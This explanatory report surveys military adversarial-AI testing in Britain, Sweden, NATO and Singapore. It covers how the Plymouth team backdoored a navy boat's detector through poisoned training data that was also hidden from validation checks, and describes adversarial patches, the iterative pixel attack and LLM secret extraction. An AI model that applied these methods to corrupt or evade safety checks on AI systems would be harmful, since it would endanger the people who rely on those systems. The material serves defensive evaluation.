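Roke's account doesn't include the number of attacks or their success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the threat the shared weak points cover. Roke then tested the principles on its own projects, including a model for detecting cancerous growths in CT scans. This is an easier test than having someone outside the company apply them.

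The NCSC has since published a fuller classification, with seven classes of attack and eight attacker goals. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the centre still regards ordinary cybersecurity as the foundation and considers many of the dedicated defences for machine learning immature and not yet widely used.

### Attacking a navy test boat

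The most detailed British test in public took place at sea. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, set out a procedure called RED-AI and tried it on an uncrewed boat. The procedure has five steps:

1. Agree with the owner what the team may attack, what is off limits and how to disclose any flaws.
2. Gather public and internal information about the system, and build a threat model from it.
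3. Attack the system, and judge how likely each attack is in practice and how much harm it would do.
4. Report the findings and recommend defences, drawing on the NCSC's principles.
5. Test again after the owner has made changes, and periodically after that.

The boat, Bauza, is an experimental platform that the Royal Navy shares with the University of Plymouth. It carries sensors that help hunt submarines, and an operator ashore normally controls it by satellite. If the link drops, an AI module takes over. The module continues the mission if its camera shows nothing ahead, and stops the boat and waits if it detects an object. An attacker who wants a collision therefore has to prevent the module from detecting another vessel.

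Walter and colleagues found many weaknesses before they ran any attacks. The module had no defences against adversarial attacks and relied on a single camera. They found no policy or risk assessment covering such attacks. Some of the software libraries had known security flaws, though an update would fix most of them.

| Attack | How the team tested it | Result | What a real attacker would need |
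|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Poisoned model on a boat at sea | Missed a vessel displaying the trigger | Access to the training data, then a physical trigger |
| Small pixel changes | Digitally altered image | Confidence fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, the cut-off for detection | Control of the live camera feed |
| Patch | Pattern added digitally to an image | Missed a vessel it had detected with 0.57 confidence | A printed pattern in view of the camera |
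| Model theft | Assessment only | Judged unlikely | Many queries, or access to the boat's computer |

The backdoor was the most convincing attack. The team wrote malware that altered the training data and put it on a USB device that posed as a keyboard, as a disgruntled employee might. Most of the antivirus programs they tried did not detect it. The malware also changed the data used to check the model, so the model appeared to work. At sea, the model recognised other vessels but failed to detect one once it displayed a multicoloured flag. Walter and colleagues report that their boat crashed into the vessel as a result. For dangerous tests, they used a much smaller boat with the same software and kept manual control of the throttle.

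At sea, large, bright triggers worked from further away than small or camouflaged ones, and the position of the sun also affected the attack. Salt and water on the camera housing weakened the trigger, but they also made the model worse at recognising ordinary vessels. The team trained a detector that caught 71% of the poisoned images, and 12% of its alarms were false.

There is less evidence that patches work. Walter and colleagues considered a patch one of the most likely attacks, since the attacker only has to place it in the boat's view. Their patch did hide a vessel, but in a digitally edited image, and the model's confidence in detecting that vessel was already fairly low. RAND's printed patches had done much worse than its digital ones. Walter's team made its patch by trying many variations and keeping those that most reduced the model's confidence. A real attacker could not see Bauza's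 confidence scores without intercepting its transmissions, and would probably have to use a stand-in model.

The team was more sceptical about small pixel changes, because anyone who could alter the camera feed in real time could probably seize the boat by simpler means. RAND made the same argument.

The Turing Institute's defence and security programme funded the work under an agreement with GCHQ. The navy was a partner in the boat, and some of the testing took place during a NATO exercise in Portugal. The three authors worked at Plymouth, one of them also at the Turing Institute, and they do not mention Dstl. Barrett appears to have designed the module under attack, which gave the team excellent inside knowledge but meant it wasn't the independent red team that a buyer would want. The paper gives no success rates over repeated trials, and the authors withheld their full report and data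 for security reasons.

Dstl has taken part in trials of this kind with larger vehicles. In one, called TORVICE, British, American and Australian forces sent robotic vehicles on missions in Australia, such as route reconnaissance, and subjected them to "a range of effects" to see how well their AI and autonomy held up under attack. The exercise resembles DARPA's plans for SABER. Dstl's public description omits what the effects were and how many missions failed. If the effects were mainly jamming, the trial would provide little evidence about attacks on the models themselves.

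### Rules that require analysis but no red team

The Ministry of Defence set out its main rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive published in November 2024. It distinguishes what a project "must" do from what it "should" do, and several of the compulsory rules concern attackers.

Security analyses must consider how an enemy could interfere with the AI, including by feeding it misleading inputs or poisoning its training data. Teams must document where their data came from, partly to keep out vulnerabilities that an enemy has planted. They must also show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs outside the conditions it was built for, which the directive notes may result from enemy action. If the remaining uncertainty is too great, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

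The directive also requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and an independent team to use the verification data. This resembles TrojAI's use of withheld models. The arrangement should stop developers from assessing their own work, but verification data contains no attacks unless someone adds them.

The rules on testing, security and assurance do not mention red teams. They don't specify who should attack a system, for how long or with how much knowledge, and they set no pass mark. The developers of the driverless supply truck, for example, must analyse the risk that someone will put stickers on a road sign, and must show that the truck behaves safely in unfamiliar conditions. A careful project would test the truck with printed stickers, but a hurried one might only write a few paragraphs about them and test the truck in fog.

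The ministry presents the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. More detailed guidance may fill some of the gaps, but *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website made with Dstl's help, says the directive's second part is not public. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners. Whittaker's summary for a law firm, *AI and Defence*, describes the handbook's templates for recording a model's purpose, risks and limitations, and its step-by-step guide to assurance, but no adversarial test.

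Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive in 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including how much evidence is enough. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisation to support it.

### The Model Arena

Advai is building a shared test platform with the Defence AI Centre and a government investment fund. The Ministry of Defence announced it in November 2025 in *Launching the AI Model Arena*, as a system for comparing up to 100 suppliers' models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform grew out of a Royal Navy project that compared models from several suppliers side by side.

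Advai (2025) explains that suppliers submit trained models, which all take the same tests. Reliability means behaving consistently in normal conditions, robustness means doing so at the edges of those conditions, and security means doing so under attack. The results go on a leaderboard. This is an advance on the written rules because a model must be tested under attack before the ministry looks at it more closely.

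Identical tests are fair to suppliers but may be too easy. If the Arena tests every model on the same altered images, it has the same weakness as GARD's first collection of printed patches, which could not be adapted to the defence being tested. The Arena could avoid this by having the same attackers spend the same amount of time on each model, instead of using the same images. Neither the ministry nor Advai has said publicly which approach the Arena uses.

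The Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. In September the Defence AI Centre held a session for suppliers interested in a three-stage Arena competition for AI that helps to control swarms. Later stages would use increasingly realistic data and bring suppliers closer to military users. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a policy brief from the American think tank CSIS, still calls the Arena a pilot. It notes that there is no set process for using the results in checks on a system after purchase, and that buyers lack the skills to judge AI. It recommends that Dstl provide secure test facilities and help to design the attacks, which would give the laboratory a part in deciding what the ministry buys.

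Britain also has an AI Security Institute and a Laboratory for AI Security Research, but Dstl runs neither.

### Coming of age or overhyped?

Patrick Hinton's *Adversarial AI: Coming of age or overhyped?* (2023) is an article for the Turing Institute's security research centre. It opens with an intelligence analyst in an underground command centre, whose software searches millions of frames from drones and satellites for ammunition dumps and vehicle parks.

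The sceptics have the stronger argument for that scene, which is almost exactly the situation RAND studied. None of the British work described here overturns RAND's findings. The Plymouth team's patch was digital, and DASA's article doesn't give the distance at which Advai's patterns work.

The case for scepticism is weaker when a machine comes close to things an enemy can touch and acts without a person checking. Bauza's module does both whenever it loses its satellite link. The experiments at sea, which came after Hinton's article or at about the same time, show that a backdoor can work despite sun, spray and a moving deck. The attacker still needs access to the training data, which requires an ordinary security breach, so ordinary precautions would make the attack much harder.

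Backdoors also weaken the reassurance about Hinton's analyst. RAND's altitude limit applied to patterns designed to fool a detector trained on clean data, but an enemy who had poisoned the training data could choose a trigger large enough to see from the air, such as an arrangement of vehicles or a painted roof. Nobody in the published British work has tested such a trigger from a surveillance aircraft.

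## How did Sweden's FOI and NATO's research groups contribute?

FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, has published surveys, demonstrations and small experiments on attacking machine learning. The public record doesn't show a standing red team or any Swedish counterpart to GARD or TrojAI, though FOI may do secret work. NATO's research groups, in which FOI and Dstl scientists have worked together, have mostly produced papers.

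### Who decides what FOI studies

FOI is a government agency under the Ministry of Defence. *Sweden and Swedish Defence* (2021), a journal article written for foreign readers, reports that about 60% of FOI's funding came from commissions and about 40% from government grants. Its largest clients were the Armed Forces, the Defence Materiel Administration (which buys their equipment), the Government Offices and the civil contingencies agency. FOI then had about 1,000 employees, some 800 of them researchers.

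Commissions now seem to bring in a larger share. In *Utgiftsområde 6* (2025), the defence chapter of its budget bill for 2026, the Swedish Government proposed a direct grant of SEK 796 million and expected commissions to bring in SEK 1,780 million, 69% of the combined total. The grant can pay for research on chemical and nuclear protection, analysis for the government, work for the police, promotion of arms exports and overheads that fees don't cover. About SEK 101 million of the grant was for support to Ukraine. AI is not among the listed purposes, although analysis for the government could include it.

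FOI's grant roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, from SEK 184 million to SEK 559 million, according to *Försvar, forskning och förändring* (2026), a report from Sweden's statistics office, SCB. Total state funding for defence research rose from SEK 1,403 million to SEK 2,370 million over the same period, and the grant's share of it rose from 13% to 24%. These figures do not show how much FOI spends on attacking AI.

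The Swedish government can also give FOI tasks directly. In July 2026, it told the Armed Forces to set up a unit that brings combat troops together with companies and business incubators, and directed FOI and other agencies to support it (*Uppdrag om stärkt försvarsinnovation och snabb anpassning*, 2026).

Unlike DARPA, which chooses its own problems, FOI mostly answers its clients' questions. This can produce good advice, but is unlikely to lead to a long contest between attackers and defenders unless a client wants to pay for one.

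FOI publishes a good deal of its work. COKI's *Swedish Defence Research Agency*, a page of open-access statistics, counts about 4,100 academic publications between 2000 and 2025, 28% of them free to read. The rest are also public, but readers may have to pay for them. FOI also has its own series of reports.

### From minivan to Siberian husky

FOI's clearest public demonstration of an adversarial attack appeared in 2018 in *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a paper by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues for a NATO meeting. An image classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a minivan. After 15 iterations of small changes to the pixels, it labelled the photograph a Siberian husky, although a person would still see a minivan. The paper shows both images beside a third that displays the changes, amplified 20 times.

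The attack uses the basic iterative method, which other researchers had already published. It starts from the original photograph $x_0$ and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big).$$

Here $J$ measures the model's error on the correct label $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows which way to move each pixel to increase that error. The step size is $\alpha$, and "clip" keeps every pixel close to its original value. The fast attack by Goodfellow and colleagues takes one large step, while the iterative method takes many small ones and can adjust its direction by recalculating the gradient each time. If each step changes a pixel by one level on a 256-level brightness scale, 15 steps can change it by at most 15 levels.

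The demonstration used a known attack on a civilian classifier, so it was not new research. The attacker had full access to the model, and the altered image went directly into the program without passing through a camera. The demonstration was useful because it showed military readers how little effort the attack takes. Svenmarck and colleagues noted that it needs only a few lines of code.

*AI Security and Insecurity* (Brynielsson, 2019), a set of slides by another FOI researcher, used the same example of a car becoming a dog. The slides also explain why FOI borrowed its attacks. A leading machine learning conference in December 2018 had 8,500 participants, ten of them from Sweden. Brynielsson described civilian research as "the driver" and thought defence researchers needed to keep up with it and apply it in specific areas. That is a realistic role for a small country, and it means FOI's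 work should be judged on its military part.

### The trouble with borrowed models

The NATO paper's most useful military argument is that armed forces often collect data for debriefings or to reconstruct events, and this data may be unsuitable for training a model. They therefore have good reason to download a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it with the little suitable data they have. Svenmarck and colleagues asked how anyone could know that the model's uploader had no bad intentions. They cited the backdoor that Gu and colleagues had planted in a US road-sign classifier, which still did damage after retraining on Swedish signs.

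This danger is probably greater for Sweden than for the United States, because a smaller military has less data of its own. Yet the paper also recommends adapting downloaded models to make up for the shortage of data. It doesn't explain how to check these models for backdoors, a problem TrojAI later addressed.

The paper also warned that a camouflage pattern on the ground could deceive a drone's object detector. RAND later ran a similar test with its Jeep. The printed patterns stopped working above about 100 feet, but the warning still applies to drones that fly low.

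Svenmarck and colleagues were rightly cautious about defences. They described four approaches:

- training on adversarial examples
- training a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of firm labels, a method known as defensive distillation
- filtering the image
- changing how the pixels are encoded

They concluded that none of these completely solved the problem, especially against an attacker who knew both the model and the defence. Researchers had already broken defensive distillation, and *Obfuscated Gradients* defeated one of the pixel encodings in 2018.

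The paper advised armed forces "to minimize external access to models and defence techniques" until better protection was available. This is a sensible precaution but a weak defence, because an attacker can train a substitute on a hidden model's outputs, as the paper describes. RAND's attack on tiny photographs without knowledge of the model also did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge. Restricting access also hinders outside testers, who need access too.

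### Tanks that became cars

*Artificially intelligent cyberattacks* (Zouave, Bruce and colleagues, 2020), an FOI report, reviewed published research on how attackers might use AI to break into ordinary computer systems. Adversarial machine learning concerns attacks on AI systems, so the report gives little information about whether an enemy could fool a Swedish classifier. It lists FOI itself as the customer, so FOI does some studies without an outside order.

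A later FOI report did involve attacks on machine learning. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics news site, seven researchers from FOI's division for cyber defence and command technology examined three ways of sabotaging such systems. In one experiment they poisoned the training images for a classifier of military vehicles, and it then classified some tanks as cars. The attack worked because a saboteur knows roughly what kind of system to expect, and anyone can find large collections of training images online. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether they could extract secret information from large language models such as ChatGPT.

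They saw few signs that anyone was using these attacks in practice, but feared this would change as AI systems spread. Their finding matches the evidence from civilian attackers, who have mostly used simpler methods.

ETN gives no success rates for the tank experiment. It is also unclear whether the poisoning planted a backdoor, which a buyer would find much harder to detect than ordinary errors. The share of images the researchers had to poison also matters, because an enemy might slip a hundred pictures into a public collection far more easily than a hundred thousand.

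FOI also builds AI systems. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the Armed Forces commissioned FOI to develop a language model for tactical planning under time pressure. FOI tried the model in two studies with 71 participants, the first at a training programme for specialist officers in Halmstad. The researchers used surveys, observation and focus groups, and found that language models could support planning but had several limitations.

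Those studies tested whether officers could work with the model, but not what would happen if an enemy planted a false report in the material it reads or tried to extract a plan from the model. FOI has staff who study such attacks, so it could run that experiment cheaply. Someone other than the model's developers should carry out the attacks.

### How a NATO research group works

Much of NATO's joint defence research goes through its Science and Technology Organization, which has a panel of national representatives for each broad field. AI falls mainly under the information systems panel. When members propose a topic, a small exploratory team usually spends up to a year assessing whether it deserves more attention. If the panel agrees that it does, and at least four member countries want to take part, the panel sets up a research task group, which normally runs for about three years.

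Countries volunteer their own scientists and pay for their time, travel and experiments. A support office near Paris helps organise the meetings and publishes the results. Task groups have no central budget for experiments, so they cannot commission a programme like GARD. Members mostly compare work their countries have already funded, then write a report or hold a symposium.

NATO's symposiums and specialist meetings depend on national money in the same way. The Swedish Armed Forces' research programme paid for the work that Svenmarck and colleagues presented at a NATO meeting. Sweden didn't join the alliance until 2024, but it already took part in NATO research as a partner.

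A task group costs little and brings together people who would otherwise work separately. It can also settle vocabulary, which is useful because DARPA and NIST mean different things by a "black-box" test. But it cannot make any country hand over a model to be attacked. The countries with the most revealing results may also have the strongest reasons to withhold them, so the published report may leave out the best evidence.

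### The hybrid warfare paper

One such group included scientists from Dstl and FOI. Its paper, *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which the Dutch aerospace centre NLR also published, won the best paper award at a NATO symposium on AI in hybrid military operations. Hybrid warfare mixes military force with methods such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation, often in ways that make it hard to prove who is responsible. Data poisoning would suit it well because an enemy could add manipulated images to a public dataset years before a conflict, and the images might never be traced.

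The paper connects robustness with availability and integrity, two aims borrowed from information security. A system is available if it works when its users need it, and it has integrity if they can rely on its output. For example, an attacker could flood a ship-detection program with false alarms until the crew switches it off, which destroys its availability. Making the program miss one particular ship would damage its integrity. This second attack is harder to measure, and the crew may never notice it, because the program seems to be working normally.

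The paper also predicts that accountability will become a requirement. Commanders would have to show why a system recommended a particular action based on particular sensor readings, and the documentation would approach what the paper calls "non-human" complexity. Good records would help investigators after an attack, for example by showing which sensor had misled the system, but they would do less to prevent one. A record could accurately show that the ship-watching program detected no ship while one was sailing past.

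### Why allies need the same tests

A robustness metric is a number that shows how well a model keeps working when something goes wrong. A simple version divides the model's accuracy under some difficult condition $c$ by its normal accuracy:

$$R_c=\frac{A_c}{A_{\text{normal}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the condition makes no difference. But a model has to cope with several conditions, and combining their scores into one figure can hide the score for the condition that matters. In this invented example, two countries each offer the alliance a ship classifier.

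| Condition | Country A's model | Country B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sensor noise | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar coast | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Deliberate attack | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The averages are equal, but only B's model would be much use against an enemy, so the alliance needs to see the score for deliberate attacks separately.

Even that score is hard to compare if the two countries tested their models differently. Suppose A's testers had the model's weights and a month to attack it, while B's testers ran a set of altered photographs from the internet. B's model might then score better only because its test was easier. An alliance therefore needs to agree on a threat model, a time limit and what counts as success.

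Shared tests matter even more when countries combine their models. Suppose both classifiers watch the same strait, and the alliance misses a ship only if both of them miss it. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that each model misses a ship under attack, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=p_A p_B+\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

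If each model misses 20% of ships and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of ships are missed by both. This rises to 12% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, and to 20% if the models always fail together, in which case the second model detects no ships that the first one missed.

Correlated mistakes are quite likely. Both countries may have adapted the same downloaded model for the reasons Svenmarck and colleagues gave, and a backdoor in that model could affect both versions. An adversarial example made for one model also often fools another. Even careful national test reports would not show the correlation, because each gives only its own model's error rate. Testers would have to run both models on the same attacked images and check whether they fail on the same ones.

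Countries could do this without showing each other their models. A common team could send out the attacked images, and each country could return its model's answers. The images would also have to include attacks designed for the combined system, since an enemy would try to fool both models at once. Or each country could place its model on a secure server run by a trusted party, much as performers uploaded their detectors to NIST in TrojAI. Somebody would have to pay for the team or the server, and a NATO task group has no money for that.

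### NATO's board, strategy and test centres

The task group behind the hybrid warfare paper then wrote a final report, as task groups usually do when they finish. NATO's political and innovation bodies took the later steps. They have more authority than a group of volunteer scientists but have been less specific about attacks.

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, contains six principles for responsible use. Under the reliability principle, AI systems should have well-defined uses and be tested for safety, security and robustness throughout their lives. That testing could cover enemy attacks, but the principle doesn't specify which attacks to test, how much the attacker knows or what counts as a pass. Britain's rules for military AI are similarly unspecific.

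In October 2022 defence ministers agreed to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO expected to finish by the end of that year. Certification could check that a project has documented its data and considered its legal duties, but it would provide much less evidence about attacks unless it also required someone to carry them out.

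NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and was more specific about testing. It aimed to create an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Members would use a network of test centres, including those affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups.

In March 2024 NATO announced that DIANA's network had 182 affiliated test centres in 28 countries. These are mostly existing laboratories and test sites that agreed to work with start-ups, and they cover many technologies besides AI. The total doesn't show how many have people who can attack a machine learning model, or how many have ever done so.

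In 2026 NATO has a strategy, a review board and a network of affiliated test centres. It has also committed to the certification standard and the alliance-wide testing system, but it is unclear how far either has become routine. There is no public sign that members' models must undergo a common adversarial test before the alliance connects them.

Pressure to connect them is growing. In the Atlantic Council report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that NATO's advantage will come from building AI into the digital systems its members share. Kunertova also thinks that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for human error and miscalculation. That is fair in a broad sense, since camouflage and sabotage are very old, but a backdoor in one widely downloaded model could reach several countries' systems at once.

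## How did Singapore use an open competition to test robustness?

Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF, asked the country's universities to work on robustness through its Robust AI Grand Challenge, a competition for research grants that began in December 2022. A civilian programme ran the competition, which was about self-driving cars. The rules, projects and funding are public, but the scores are not.

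### Why a defence ministry asked about cars

DSO National Laboratories, the Future Systems and Technology Directorate and AI Singapore wrote the challenge question together. DSO does research for the defence ministry and the armed forces. According to MINDEF (2022), it began in 1972 with three new graduates studying electronic warfare and had over 2,000 employees fifty years later. The Directorate, part of the ministry's headquarters, organised the challenge on the defence side. AI Singapore, the civilian partner, brings together the country's research institutions and AI companies, according to *Heng Chee How on how SAF’s DIS and AI Singapore* in Petir, the governing party's magazine.

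DSO was already working on the problem, and at an exhibition in July 2022 it showed an image-recognition system designed to resist deceptive patterns. DSO scientist Terence Neo said such a pattern could hide a tank or make it look like something harmless. DSO's defences included denoising, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes from an image before the model processes it. MINDEF published no test results. Researchers at Sweden's FOI had warned in 2018 that filtering images did not completely solve the problem.

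*Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Heng Chee How* (Heng, 2023) explains why the ministry went to outsiders. Much of Singapore's traditional defence research took place in-house, but Heng argued that no single organisation had a monopoly on AI. As a small country, Singapore also has few specialists to spare. GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025) reports that an official at the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), the ministry's engineering agency, later gave limited resources as a reason to collaborate.

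Self-driving cars were a convenient subject because university researchers can study them without a security clearance and publish what they find. Heng mentioned that the Army would soon use unmanned ground vehicles to carry supplies, and these have to recognise obstacles and judge distances much as a car does. Cars also pass close to objects that an attacker can alter, the situation in which the results of RAND's desert tests were least reassuring. City streets are still a poor substitute for a battlefield, where there may be no lane markings and the enemy has time to prepare the route.

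### Who could enter, and for how much

The competition was only partly open. The official call, AI Singapore's *Robust AI Grand Challenge*, invited applications only from local universities and research institutes, though they could bring in companies and other collaborators. Seven teams applied. A committee chose three in July 2023, according to AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023).

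Stage 1 offered each team up to S$4 million over three years, with real-world data and physical trials. In Stage 2, deserving teams could get up to S$5 million over two years to adapt their work with government agencies for civilian and military use. The organisers would decide on Stage 2 in a final evaluation near the end of Stage 1.

The challenge therefore worked more like GARD, which funded selected teams, than like TrojAI's leaderboard, which anyone could enter.

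### The 80% criterion

The teams had to design vision systems that recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after "physical testing-time adversarial attacks". "Testing-time" means the attack comes after training, which rules out data poisoning and backdoors. "Physical" rules out an intruder who alters images inside the car's computer.

The criterion applies to three tasks. Object detection finds and labels objects such as pedestrians. Stereo depth estimation compares images from two cameras to work out how far away things are. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or car.

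Let $N$ be the system's accuracy without an attack and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the defence in place, as in DARPA's scores. The most natural reading of the criterion is

$$\frac{M}{N}\ge 0.8.$$

A system that is 90% accurate before the attack passes if it is at least 72% accurate under attack, because $0.8\times0.9=0.72$.

This is easier to understand than DARPA's scores, but it leaves out $P$, the accuracy under attack with no defence. The next table shows why that matters. Its last column is DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit, the share of the lost accuracy that the defence recovers.

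| Attack | $N$ | $P$ | $M$ | Accuracy kept ($M/N$) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 10% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Moderate | 90% | 70% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Weak | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0.83 | 0 |

The first system has an excellent defence, the second has one that barely helps, and the third has one that does nothing, yet all three pass. DARPA had warned that a weak attack can inflate a score in this way.

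The wording is also ambiguous, because "recover" could mean regaining 80% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The system would then need to be 74% accurate under the strong attack and 87% accurate under the weak one.

"Original accuracy" is also unclear, since a defence often makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a defended system is 60% accurate normally and 50% accurate under attack. It passes if measured against its own normal accuracy, because it keeps 83% of it, but fails if measured against the 90% that the undefended system achieved, because it keeps only 56% of that. The stricter comparison is better because otherwise a team could pass by making its car perform worse in normal traffic.

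Depth estimation outputs a distance rather than a label, so a tester also has to choose how large an error still counts as correct. More systems will pass if an estimate may be off by five metres than if it may be off by one.

The public call doesn't specify the attacks, who chooses them or how much the attacker knows. These details matter more than the 80% figure, because a fixed set of printed patches, like GARD's first collection, would be a much easier test than an attacker who had studied the defence. The organisers may have specified them in documents for applicants.

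### Three defences, and the attacks that came with them

Rui Tan of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) led a project on moving target defence, an idea from cybersecurity. AI Singapore's *Holistic Moving Target Defence for Autonomous Driving Perception* explains that most defences assume an attacker who doesn't know about them, and fail once the attacker finds out. Tan's team wanted to change a self-driving car's neural networks faster than an attacker could study them.

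The Singapore Institute of Technology (SIT), a partner in the project, describes two ways to do this in *Holistic Moving Target Defence for Autonomous Driving (stage 1a)*. The first is a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights for other networks and so can keep producing new ones. The second is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network each time it runs.

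The approach suits defence against physical attacks. A printed pattern cannot change once it is on the road, so the attacker has to design it without knowing which network will process it. But switching networks helps only if they make different mistakes. If a pattern fools nine networks out of ten, choosing one at random defeats it only a tenth of the time. An attacker who knows how the car generates its networks could design a pattern that works against many of them.

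A paper on one of the team's defences won a best paper award at an IEEE conference on AI in 2025. The defence trains several segmentation models on adversarial examples and uses whichever is most confident about a given image. The published experiments used public datasets, so they don't show that a car on a road would meet the 80% criterion. Relying on confidence may create a weakness, since an attacker needs to make only one of the models confidently wrong.

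Yang Liu, also at NTU, led a team that included the government research agency A*STAR. AI Singapore's *Towards Building Unified Autonomous Vehicle Scene Representation for Physical AV Adversarial Attacks* criticises existing physical attacks for varying only one or two conditions at a time. Liu's team planned to store the whole scene around a car in a neural network that can generate new views of it with different weather, light and traffic. They could then search for attacks that work in many conditions, and build defences that compare data from several cameras and other types of sensor. A generated scene is much cheaper than a road trial, but road trials would still be necessary because RAND's patches worked far better in digital images than on a real Jeep.

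The third team, under Shuzhi Sam Ge at the National University of Singapore, proposed a system that adjusts its own network in real time when it is attacked. The proposal combined machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable. AI Singapore's *Development of Stable, Robust and Secure Intelligent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* also lists new attacks and "trustworthy evaluation" among the project's goals.

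All three teams planned to develop attacks as well as defences. Tan's team promised databases of adversarial examples, and a recruitment sheet from SIT lists a paper by the team's members on invisible stripes of light that make a car misread a traffic sign. Liu's team offered its attacks as a benchmark for other people's models. Developing both helps a team quickly discover which of its ideas fail, but it does not replace an independent test.

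DSO could have supplied an outside test. SIT promised in its sheet that the team's solutions would be tested and deployed on DSO's own autonomous vehicle. DSO had no defence of its own in the competition, but it was not a complete outsider because it was also guiding the project. It is not known whether DSO staff chose the attacks.

### Nineteen attacks

The fullest description of any test equipment is in Jie Zhang's 2025 slides, *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI*. Zhang describes a platform for evaluating the robustness of autonomous vehicles, calls it the largest in Singapore and credits the defence ministry with organising it. Zhang works at A*STAR, which had researchers in two of the funded teams. The slides don't mention the Grand Challenge, but the platform was probably part of it, because the ministry, the subject and the physical tests all match.

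The platform has at least 19 attacks, 13 defences, 14 models and 6 datasets. The physical tests take place at a national centre. One picture shows a fake person who makes a car slow down or brake on a bridge. In another, someone holds a patch at a pedestrian crossing and the car misjudges the distance. The fake person is useful evidence because RAND's study left out decoys. Making a supply vehicle stop on a bridge could be as valuable to an enemy as hiding an obstacle from the vehicle.

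Zhang gives no scores. The platform is broad, but the numbers don't measure how hard its tests are. The parts can combine into more than 20,000 tests, though many combinations would make no sense, such as a depth attack on a segmentation model. Nobody could run more than a small fraction of these with a real car, so the result depends on which ones the testers pick.

It also depends on how they combine the scores. Suppose a defended system keeps 84% of its accuracy against 18 of the attacks and 8% against the nineteenth. On average it keeps

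$$\frac{18\times0.84+0.08}{19}=0.80,$$

which is just enough to pass. A real attacker would use the nineteenth attack every time. The worst result is therefore a better guide than the average.

### No published winner

If the teams used their full three years, Stage 1 ended around July 2026. It may have ended sooner, since Zhen, an A*STAR researcher in Ge's team, lists the grant as running from 2023 to 2025. Both SIT and A*STAR label their projects "Stage 1a", which suggests that the organisers split the first stage in two, perhaps with a review in the middle.

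AI Singapore now lists the competition among its past challenges, but gives no scores and names no winner or team that advanced to Stage 2. There is no public sign that the ministry has put any of the defences into a military vehicle. DSO's chief executive, Cheong Chee Hoo, said in 2023 that DSO would help the teams bring their ideas "to fruition", so it may have adopted something without announcing it. It is equally possible that no system reached 80%, or that several did against attacks that were too easy.

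In May 2026 the ministry tried a different kind of competition. Its technology directorate and France's military AI agency invited proposals on three problems, one of which was how to make autonomous systems safe, reliable and robust. Cap Vista's *AI Joint Challenge* was open to companies and universities worldwide, and offered contracts for trials with military users instead of research grants, which brings the work closer to a purchase. But the robustness problem refers to "complex environments" and doesn't mention an attacker, so a company could propose a vehicle that copes well with mud and rain without addressing deliberate attacks.

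### What ministers have said

Singapore's defence sector has had principles for AI since 2021. The then defence minister told an international summit that they include "appropriate levels of testing and assurance" and designing systems from the start to withstand cyber and adversarial threats (Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). Ng didn't say what level is appropriate. Like Britain's directive and NATO's strategy, the principles assume that enemies will attack AI but don't specify who should simulate those attacks.

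More detailed rules may follow. GovInsider reported in March 2025 that DSTA was working with industry and universities on ways to verify and validate AI in autonomous systems, and that the armed forces' new AI centre had made robust AI one of its priorities.

In *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad*, Zaqy Mohamad (2026) described trials of drone swarms in military exercises and warned that small states could lose access to advanced technology. Leong (2026), the ministry's top civil servant, discussed who is accountable when AI agents act on their own in *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*. Neither speech described a test in which someone attacks the armed forces' own AI.

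### Language models

DSO has built a language model with the French company Mistral because it wanted one it could run on its own computers, without depending on a foreign supplier. Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* reports that the model did very well for its class on tests of Southeast Asian languages and met DSO's performance threshold. Those results don't show whether an enemy could make the model leak secrets or mislead it with a planted document, and DSO has not published any results from tests of such attacks.

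The two organisations have moved on to small reasoning models for autonomous systems in the field. Such a model could face both physical attacks like those in the Grand Challenge and attacks through language, so it would be harder to test than a car's cameras or a chatbot.

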